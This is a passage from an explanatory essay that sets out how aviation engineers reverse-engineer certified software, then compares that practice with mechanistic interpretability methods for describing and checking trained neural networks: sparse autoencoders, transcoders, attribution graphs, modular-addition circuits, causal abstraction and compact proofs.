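### Working backwards from the code

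Verocel and DeWalt's firm studied the practice with FAA funding. Their final report, *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), recommends a process that works at any level of the V. Engineers start from a detailed description, write a more abstract one, review each alone, and then check whether the two agree.

Suppose engineers receive the overspeed alarm without any documents, and the code still contains the programmer's mistake, a limit of 350 knots instead of 340. Their work might go like this:

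| Step | In the overspeed alarm |
|---|---|
| Fix the version of the code | Record the exact files, so that nobody changes them halfway through |
| Review the code alone | Look for broken coding rules and contradictions, such as a loop that reads four samples from a list of three |
| Write low-level requirements | "Warn after two consecutive medians above 350 knots" |
| Review the requirements alone | Check that each one is clear and testable |
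| Compare the two | Check that every requirement has code and every piece of code has a requirement |
| Ask an expert | Someone who knows the aircraft points out that its limit is 340 knots |

The engineers can then write high-level requirements from the low-level ones in the same way, and compare these with the system requirements.

The wrong limit goes undetected until the last step. In ordinary development, a programmer can assume that the requirement is right and change the code wherever it doesn't match. Engineers who work backwards from existing code know little or nothing about whether that code is correct. If it conflicts with the new requirement, they can't assume which one is wrong, and both could be wrong even if they match.

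Romanski and colleagues define reverse engineering by where the information comes from. Requirements written after the code therefore don't count as reverse engineering if the engineers who wrote them never saw the code. A match between those requirements and the code would be much better evidence than if one had been copied from the other.

### The record of approved projects

Romanski and colleagues found very little published research on reverse engineering of safety-critical software, so they used records from Verocel, a company that sells this service. Romanski ran Verocel, and Daniels worked for its British branch. The team chose 13 projects with about 250,000 lines of code, not counting blank lines and comments. About 61% of the code was for Level A and 38% for Level B. Certifiers had approved all 13 projects.

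Verocel's engineers had recorded 2,064 serious problems. Developers had to fix some of them and were expected to fix the rest unless they could justify leaving them. An example of the less severe kind is a square root function that returns a wrong value for negative numbers, in a program that never passes it a negative number.

| How the engineers found the problem | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
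| Analysis, typically while writing the more abstract description | 1,108 | 54% |
| Formal review | 315 | 15% |
| Noticed while working on something else | 168 | 8% |
| Functional tests | 364 | 18% |
| Analysis of structural coverage | 87 | 4% |
| System tests | 22 | 1% |

The first three rows, which depend on engineers' judgement, make up 77% of the total. The code contained 71% of the problems, even though it already ran and its developers had debugged it. To write a requirement for a function, an engineer has to work out what the function does in every case, including the cases its programmer forgot. For example, an engineer writing a requirement that the function reject a missing input may discover that the code never checks for one.

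These figures don't show that reading is better than testing. The engineers wrote the full set of tests only after the low-level requirements, when they had already found many of the problems. Verocel also did little system testing, because its customers usually did that themselves.

Romanski and colleagues also compared their record with published statistics on military software built in the usual order. They estimated about 10 serious defects per thousand lines for that software, against eight in Verocel's projects. After delivery, they expected about one serious defect per thousand lines in the military software, while Verocel's customers reported only a few inconsequential defects. The comparison is weak because Verocel received code that others had already debugged, while the military figures include errors from the first requirement onwards. All 13 projects won approval, so they can't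 be used to estimate how often reverse engineering fails.

A 2010 survey gives a slightly wider view, with 162 answers about software, roughly 30% from certifiers and the rest from industry. Only one respondent reported never having had a project approved. But 18% of the certifiers said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering, while developers reported that certifiers had initially rejected fewer than 5% of theirs. When asked whether such projects have more problems than others, 27 engineers answered "about the same", 13 "more" and seven "fewer". Romanski and colleagues admit that the question was ambiguous, because it could refer to problems with the process or the software. The survey does show that reverse engineering was common. About a third of those who answered a question on low-level requirements said they wrote more than half of theirs from code.

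*Adapting DO-178C processes by implementing a reverse engineering technique* (Bingol, Deniz and colleagues, 2014), which came from outside Verocel, reported that its method made certification faster than developing the software from scratch. This speed gives companies a reason to use reverse engineering, but it has no direct bearing on safety.

### A library for the Boeing 787

The study's most demanding software example is a runtime library for Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. A runtime library is code that a program calls while it runs, for instance to calculate a sine. The company AdaCore had developed the library, and Verocel wrote the missing documents. The FAA accepted the library for the Boeing 787, in applications up to Level A.

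Verocel's engineers took the high-level requirements mainly from the Ada reference manual, which specifies what each part of the language should do. They wrote the architecture and the low-level requirements from the code, and people from AdaCore checked that these documents reflected what the developers had intended.

The engineers could not deduce from the code how precise the mathematical functions had to be. An engineer can measure that a sine function is never wrong by more than, say, one part in a trillion, but can't tell from that measurement whether the aircraft needs such precision or whether one part in a million would be enough.

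Romanski and colleagues used this project to validate their recommended process, and found the two consistent. This is a weak test, because both were based on the same company's practice. They also found gaps, however. Verocel's standard plans didn't mention outside experts, and its review checklist had no item on whether the requirements were too similar to the code. Certifiers had approved the library anyway, so approval alone doesn't show that a project met these conditions.

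### A faithful description of the wrong behaviour

Romanski and colleagues warn that comparing a recovered description with the code can show only that the description is faithful, meaning that it matches what the software does. The comparison can't show that the behaviour is right or that nothing is missing. For example, if an alarm is wrongly programmed to warn above 350 knots, the description "warn above 350 knots" is still faithful.

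This is most dangerous for unintended functions. In the fire-extinguishing software, the coverage report exposed the forgotten workshop mode because nobody had written a requirement for it. Engineers who work backwards from the code may well write one, such as "Release the gas when workshop mode is on." Testers then test it, the coverage report shows no gap, and a reviewer finds a complete set of trace links. Romanski and colleagues describe the same risk with leftover debugging code, which no longer looks superfluous once it has requirements and tests. Careless reverse engineering can therefore disable the coverage check for unintended functions, one of the checks it was supposed to restore.

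Romanski and colleagues give another example, in which the extra code had a good reason. An aircraft door had a latch that opened on an electrical pulse. Engineers replaced it with a faster latch, which closed again before the door could open, so a programmer added a delay to hold the latch open longer. The door worked, but the longer pulse heated a wire and created a fire hazard. A faithful description of the code would include the delay, and the door would pass its tests, but neither would reveal the danger to someone who didn't know about the wire. Romanski and colleagues therefore want engineers to treat such additions as derived requirements, so that the safety assessors see them.

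### Restating the code

Romanski and colleagues would not allow low-level requirements that only restate the code. An engineer could translate the alarm code into "if m1 > 350 and m2 > 350, set w to 1" without knowing that it concerns an aircraft. Tests written from that sentence would compare the code with a restatement of itself, so they would be poor at finding wrong, missing or unintended functions.

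An acceptable requirement adds information that isn't in the code. It might specify that m1 and m2 are medians of recent airspeed readings, that w switches on the alarm, and that the software waits for a second high median to avoid false warnings. A reviewer can then ask whether one median would have been enough.

A description can also be too abstract. "Warn the crew of an overspeed" is true of the code, but it leaves out so much detail that a reviewer can't check the code against it and may overlook the filter. Engineers can add intermediate levels to make each step smaller, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

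### People who know what the software is for

Ordinary development starts with experts on the intended behaviour, because somebody has to write the requirements. In reverse engineering, these experts can easily be left out because the software already works. Romanski and colleagues consider them critical to any reverse-engineering project, and expect most projects to need a team because few people understand both an aircraft system and its code.

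In one of their examples, a system requirement forbids reverse thrust unless the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. An engineer working from the code might write, "Set REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 at this address is zero." To connect the two, the team has to know whether TRUE means "forbidden", whether a zero means the aircraft is in the air, and how quickly the bit changes after touchdown. An engineer who sees the system working may simply assume the answers are right.

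In a second project, on two programmable chips for a military aircraft, the customer's expert left partway through and the replacement knew the system less well. By then, Verocel's engineers understood the chips well enough to criticise the design. The chips correctly handled two signals that arrived one after the other, and treated simultaneous signals as if they had arrived in very close sequence. Verocel's engineers wanted a safety margin, because temperature and small differences between components could shift the timing. The customer was reluctant to change something that worked in the laboratory, and Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the customer dealt with the problem. The engineers needed to know how electronics behave outside a laboratory to find this fault, but they didn't need to know the original designer's intentions.

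### Three tests for a description of a network

Romanski and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but their lessons apply to any description that people write after the fact. For a pedestrian detector, they suggest these tests:

| Test | Question | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Does the network really compute this? | "This part detects faces", when it responds to any pale oval |
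| More abstract than the implementation | Does the description explain anything that the arithmetic doesn't? | A list of all 25 million weights |
| Checked against independently stated intent | Is this what people wanted, according to someone who didn't get the answer from the network? | "The detector treats a zebra crossing as evidence of a pedestrian" |

When a description fails either of the first two tests, researchers should improve it or discard it. If it fails the third, the fault may lie in the network rather than the description. If the detector does rely on zebra crossings, engineers need to know, because people also cross the road elsewhere.

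The first two tests conflict. The weights describe the network with perfect accuracy but explain almost nothing. A short sentence explains more but omits some of what the network does, which may include the unintended function. Dmitriev and colleagues counted their trained sign reader as its own low-level requirements, which merely restates the code by the standard of Romanski and colleagues.

Interpretability researchers have methods for describing what happens inside trained networks, and formal measures of how faithful those descriptions are. The third test needs information from outside the network, which the high-level requirements supply for the detector as a whole but not for its parts. Verocel could look up what each Ada function should do, but no manual specifies this for the twentieth layer of a pedestrian detector.

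Engineers could still write some rules before anyone looks inside the network, for example that the detector should react to people and not to their surroundings. A rule like this doesn't specify any part of the network, but it is enough to show that relying on zebra crossings is a fault. They should write it first because a researcher who already knows that the network uses zebra crossings can easily justify this by pointing out that people often cross there.

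### What source code offers that weights don't

Verocel's engineers also had much better material to start from than a list of weights:

| In source code | How it helps | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Names and comments | A function called "median" suggests its purpose | A weight has only a position |
| Separate functions and files | Engineers can describe and review one small piece at a time | There are network layers, but nobody divided them by task |
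| Declared interfaces | They show what passes between parts, and which values are allowed | Numbers pass between layers without units or stated meanings |
| Branches | An "if" shows where the behaviour changes | The same arithmetic runs for every input |
| Programmers who may still be reachable | They can explain why they wrote something | The engineers can explain the training, but not a particular weight |

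Source code can also contradict itself. If a list has places numbered 0 to 9 and a loop reads places 1 to 10, an engineer can see the mistake without knowing what the program is for. Weights can't contradict each other this way, because no value of one weight breaks a rule set by another. Verocel's records don't show how many of the 1,464 problems in the code were of this kind. If many were, researchers who describe a network should expect to find fewer faults in the process than Verocel's engineers did.

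Machine code is a closer comparison, because it usually lacks comments and most names. GrammaTech's *Reverse Architecting Software Binaries* describes the software company's work for an American military research agency on recovering a program's design without its source code. One proposed use is to look for unexpected and possibly malicious functions, and a reviewer would want to use a description of a network for the same purpose. But machine code still consists of separate instructions, with jumps and calls that follow a program somebody designed. Aviation offers little precedent even for this easier case. In the 2010 survey, 55 of the 61 people who answered the question said they never produced source code from machine code.

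## What can interpretability recover from a trained network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its outputs. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that appear to stand for something recognisable, and circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who work on this at three AI companies, compare the field to biology because nobody programmed the mechanisms they study.

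### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

The obvious way to describe a network is to describe its neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition: the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
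|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Child | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one concept is present at a time, the two numbers together identify it, but the first number alone is not enough to tell a bicycle from a child.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its input is the list of activations x at one point in the original network, recorded over many texts or images. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

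f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers usually keep the columns of W_d at a fixed length, since training could otherwise nearly eliminate the penalty by making f tiny and W_d huge. In the example, a good autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into one active feature.

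The output is a list of unnamed features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common way to name them automatically. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. If the predictions correlate poorly with the real activations, the system tries another explanation.

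A plausible name for a feature can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mistook one feature for "the sum ends in 5". It responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so it would not respond to 7 + 8, even though that sum also ends in 5. The researchers could discover the mistake because they could check every pair of numbers below 100. The same check is impossible for a feature named "harmful request", because nobody can list every text that might activate it.

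### Replacing part of a network with a transcoder

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder approximates that computation, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

Each network layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output y from a small number of active features. Its loss has the same form as before:

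L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the activations at one network layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer design makes the result easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version moved them all into the first network layer. But the original network may use the repeated steps, in which case the simpler account is less accurate.

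### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one output. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". To build the graph, they:

1. ran the model on this prompt and recorded the active features;
2. added the transcoder's errors back as separate items, so that the calculation gave exactly the original output;
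3. fixed the attention at the values it had on this prompt;
4. calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one;
5. removed the items that had little effect on the output.

With the attention fixed, the contributions add up. If a feature has activation a and its connection to a later feature has weight w, it contributes a × w. Contributions of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 would give the later feature a total input of 1.4. In the finished graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, and those features lead to "DAG".

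The fourth step can produce millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the less important ones typically leaves a tenth of the items and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections.

The graph is valid for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the modified model is guaranteed to match the original only on that prompt, because the added errors are specific to that prompt.

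### Splitting the weights into pieces

A transcoder is a substitute for part of the network, so an engineer who wants to change the network can't easily tell from it which weights to edit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore split up the weights themselves. They start with a trained network and a collection of text, and write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

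W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is present in its input and adds that amount of another pattern, u, to the output. A helper network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces matter and removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.

The words "any combination" make this a strict condition. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tests some at random and also searches for the most damaging ones.

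The method outputs a set of pieces and a record of when each one matters. For example, two of the pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected, which engineers take for granted when they edit ordinary source code.

### A network that adds modulo 113

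The best complete description so far is of a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised these pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it answered nearly all of the rest correctly.

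The network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. This handles the remainder automatically, just as four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then computes the following:

1. It turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b into (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It combines the two points into the point for their sum:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

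   sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. It gives each possible answer c the score

   cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is not enough, however, because some wrong answers score almost as well. The network used five. If all five count equally, these are the scores of the right answer to 100 + 50 and of one wrong answer:

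| Frequency k | Score of 37 (right) | Score of 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They then found that the matrix that turns the outputs of the MLP's 512 neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' output along these patterns.

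They also changed the network to see whether it depended on these quantities:

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | Rises by 3% |
| Remove one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rises sharply |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the MLP's output | Falls by 50% |
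| Remove the ten patterns from the MLP's output | Becomes worse than guessing at random |

The loss fell in two of the tests, which suggests that the parts outside the description were mostly noise.

This description does well on all three tests. It predicts the effect of changes to the network, it explains far more than a list of weights, and the definition of modular addition gives an independent standard for the right answer. But the case was unusually easy. Engineers could check this network without any description by running all 12,769 input pairs. The analysis still took a lot of manual work.

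### Does the description survive retraining?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many similar networks to add modulo 59. They reported that some used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock, while others used a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the average of the two points:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

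The second factor depends on the sum, as it should, but the first depends on the difference between the numbers and can reduce the result to zero. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, it answered 33% of the problems correctly, compared with 91% when it had three circles.

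Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its width and how much it relied on attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. An engineer who changed a training setting could therefore get a network that the old description didn't fit, even though its answers were still perfect.

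McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these networks follow one general plan, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and only the right answer fits every group. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks' groups are less exact, and the groups' frequencies differ from one network to another.

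In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed nearly the same disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The paper concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, a general description of the network can survive retraining, much as an architecture document can survive a rewrite of the code, but engineers would have to recover the frequencies and the role of each neuron again. The Clock description passed every test that Nanda and colleagues tried, yet it is disputed, so passing such tests may not rule out a rival description.

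### How much of a language model can researchers describe?

Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. When they replaced all the model's MLPs with it, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of a set of prompts that left out the easiest tokens. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

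Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement model to suggest explanations for single prompts, with the errors added back, and then test the explanations by changing features in the original model. They don't use it as a design document, which a reviewer would reject if it correctly predicted the software's output only half the time. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

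One common cause of failure is that the graphs take attention as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

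Another cause is that the transcoder fits unusual text poorly. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause because almost every item in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. This seriously limits the search for unintended functions, because unusual inputs may well trigger them.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 67 million weights. They express the quality of a decomposition as the share of the original training that would produce an equally good model:

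| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All recovered pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with any estimated importance for each token | 2.94 | 12% |

All the pieces together nearly reproduce the model, but the few marked as important for each token leave out a lot. The decomposition also fails when a program searches long enough for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search. They compare their result with an earlier sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which scored 10% after replacing the activations at just one layer, though the models are too different for a close comparison.

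Researchers have begun to apply weight decomposition to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) links pieces of the weights to the features they read and write, and demonstrates this on Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete descriptions of networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress more directly. Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but it now prioritises safety work that could matter within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Neither team has shown that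 a full description is impossible, but developers shouldn't plan on having one soon.

### What AI agents can do

AI systems already write most feature names, since no team of people could read examples for 30 million features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent also chooses which features to study and improves its explanations through repeated experiments.

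Circuit analysis is harder to automate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that programs increasingly find the parts of a circuit, but people still do most of the explaining of what those parts do. Several groups built agents for that step in 2026, but the agents' explanations are difficult to evaluate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent's explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement was a poor guide to their quality. One problem is that the language model may have been trained on the experts' published explanation and simply repeat it.

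Agents could make it practical to recover a new description after every retraining, which would take people far too long. They would also produce more descriptions than people could review.

### Comparison with the V-model's documents

Each method produces something that resembles a record from conventional engineering:

| Product | Closest engineering record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A list of variables | Reliable names, units and allowed values |
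| Pieces of the weights | Source code cut into fragments | The job that each fragment should do |
| Circuits | Software units | A requirement for each unit |
| Attribution graph | A log of one run | What happens on other inputs |

A log of the overspeed alarm, unlike its design document, may not reveal the alarm's exact limit. If the log records two medians of 345 knots followed by a warning, the limit could be 340 or 344. Engineers still use logs to locate faults, and attribution graphs can help in the same way. If a braking network failed to stop for a cyclist, a graph might show that it had mistaken the cyclist for a road sign, which would give engineers a place to start.

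Circuits come closer to a design document. In the modular addition network, a tester can enter two numbers and check whether the MLP produces the sine and cosine of their sum. Low-level tests of neural networks usually lack a correct intermediate value to check against, but here the recovered algorithm provides one. No one has a comparable account of a whole commercial language model.

Interpretability has not yet recovered anything like a full architecture document from a trained network. Ameisen and colleagues could calculate connections that hold between features for every prompt, but found most of them hard to understand. They had more success with arithmetic, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5.

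A July 2026 result describes Claude as a whole. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research, the model has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. This distinction might become one line of an architecture document, but it doesn't divide the automatic processing into components.

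### Do networks have separate parts?

An architecture document is possible only if the network has parts that someone can describe separately. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their model used an average of 205 pieces per token, about 2% of the roughly 10,000 in use. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons worked mainly with one frequency each. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that, contrary to the usual view, even individual neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

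A network can also look more complicated than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that multiply modulo a prime number convert multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. These networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier method than the one for addition. The paper attributes this to researchers using the wrong mathematical tool, and shows that one suited to multiplication reveals clear groups of neurons.

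The loss functions reward decompositions that use few parts at a time, so finding such parts is weaker evidence than it seems. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input, because otherwise nobody could decompose them. A decomposition whose few active parts closely reproduced the model's behaviour would be stronger evidence, but so far the active parts don't reproduce it closely.

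The parts that interpretability finds also depend on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only many narrower features, and larger transcoders produced even narrower ones. If the number of parts changes with the size of the transcoder, a reviewer can't tell which division belongs to the network.

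The parts also don't always form the procedure that an engineer would expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining features that promote answers of about the right size with others that promote answers ending in 5, which gives 95, rather than by adding the digits and carrying the one. These features can be described separately, but almost none of them represents the full answer until the last few network layers. A unit test could check that a feature favours numbers ending in 5, but passing it would be weak evidence that the model adds correctly.

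Researchers have fairly well established that networks use only a small share of their parts on each input. But engineers can test parts separately only when few things pass between them, and researchers have not shown that this is true of large language models. With 205 parts active at a single token, 20,910 pairs might affect each other. Most of them probably don't, but an architecture document would have to identify the ones that do.

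## How can a recovered description be checked?

Nanda and colleagues tested their description of the modular addition network by changing parts of the network and measuring the loss. Researchers have since developed more general tests of whether a description is faithful. None of these tests can show that the network does what people want, because that has to be checked against a requirement from outside the network.

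### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. A researcher thinks that it adds a and b first and holds the result at one site, such as a group of neurons. To test this, the researcher can:

1. run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6;
2. run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the site, which should stand for 9;
3. run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the site's activations with the recorded ones.

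The output should now be 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

A single swap can mislead them:

| What the site really holds | Output with the value from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the value from (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 14 + 2 = 16 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

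With (4, 5, 6), the output is 12 if the site holds the sum of any two of the numbers. Researchers therefore test swaps on many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

A description that predicts every such change correctly is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal definition. Call the network L, and write the description as a small program H. One mapping, τ, translates the network's state into values of the program's variables. Another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the program. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every change i that ω covers,

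τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i).

In the example, inserting the activations for 9 into the network must have the same effect as setting the variable a + b to 9 in the program.

This agreement doesn't show where the network holds each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version of the definition assigns each variable its own set of neurons, but networks rarely separate variables this way. For example, if one neuron holds (a + b) + 2c and another holds (a + b) − 2c, neither holds a + b, but their average does. To change a + b without changing c, researchers would have to change the average and keep the difference fixed.

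Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers found no set of neurons that held the answer for one pair, but they found it after rotating the activations, which recombines neurons much as the average does. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the mapping until the swaps give the predicted outputs. Most of the objections below arise because this method trains the mapping to pass the test.

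### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Researchers make many changes that should not matter if the description is right, and check that the network still performs about as well as before. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, they make a change that should alter the output in a particular way.

Suppose the description of the adding network is that one site holds a + b, another holds c, and nothing else matters. For the input (1, 2, 3), researchers could take the first site's activations from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3, the second site's from (7, 5, 3), where c is also 3, and everything else from random inputs. The output should still be 6. If it often changes, the description leaves out either something else the sites hold or another part the network uses.

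Geiger and colleagues class this kind of replacement as an interchange intervention too. In practice, causal scrubbing differs from a swap at one site because it also disturbs the other routes the network could use to get its answer. A swap at one site leaves the rest of the network intact, so it may succeed even if the network normally uses one of those other routes.

Both methods normally test a sample of inputs and report an average. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a few thousand swaps will probably miss it.

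### Proving how often a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used descriptions to prove results about every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

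The networks have one attention head and no MLP. The head takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the weight on a number is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and that the head copies the numbers it attends to. For the input (3, 7, 12, 10), about 92% of the weight goes to 12, so the network outputs 12.

Their proofs consist of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a figure from the network's weights, and the argument shows that this figure can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that the program performs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

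| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat many of the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the matrices with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use simple approximations with a cruder limit on their errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

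The second strategy works because attention takes an average, so if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more varied ones. To cover (20, 31, 50, 12), for example, the program checks inputs that have 50 as the largest number, 12 at the end and only one other number, such as (20, 20, 50, 12) and (31, 31, 50, 12). This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations to check. The program also assumes the least favourable order, so it sometimes counts the network as wrong on an input it gets right.

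The shorter proofs rely more on the description. For instance, the weight on a number hardly depends on which number comes last, so the program can skip many combinations of the two. But the description is only approximately true, so the program has to use the worst case for whatever the description leaves out.

### Why small unexplained parts weaken a proof

Suppose a description leaves out 10,000 small contributions to the output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. When the right answer's score leads the next one by 10, the network will almost certainly get it right, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show that this never happens.

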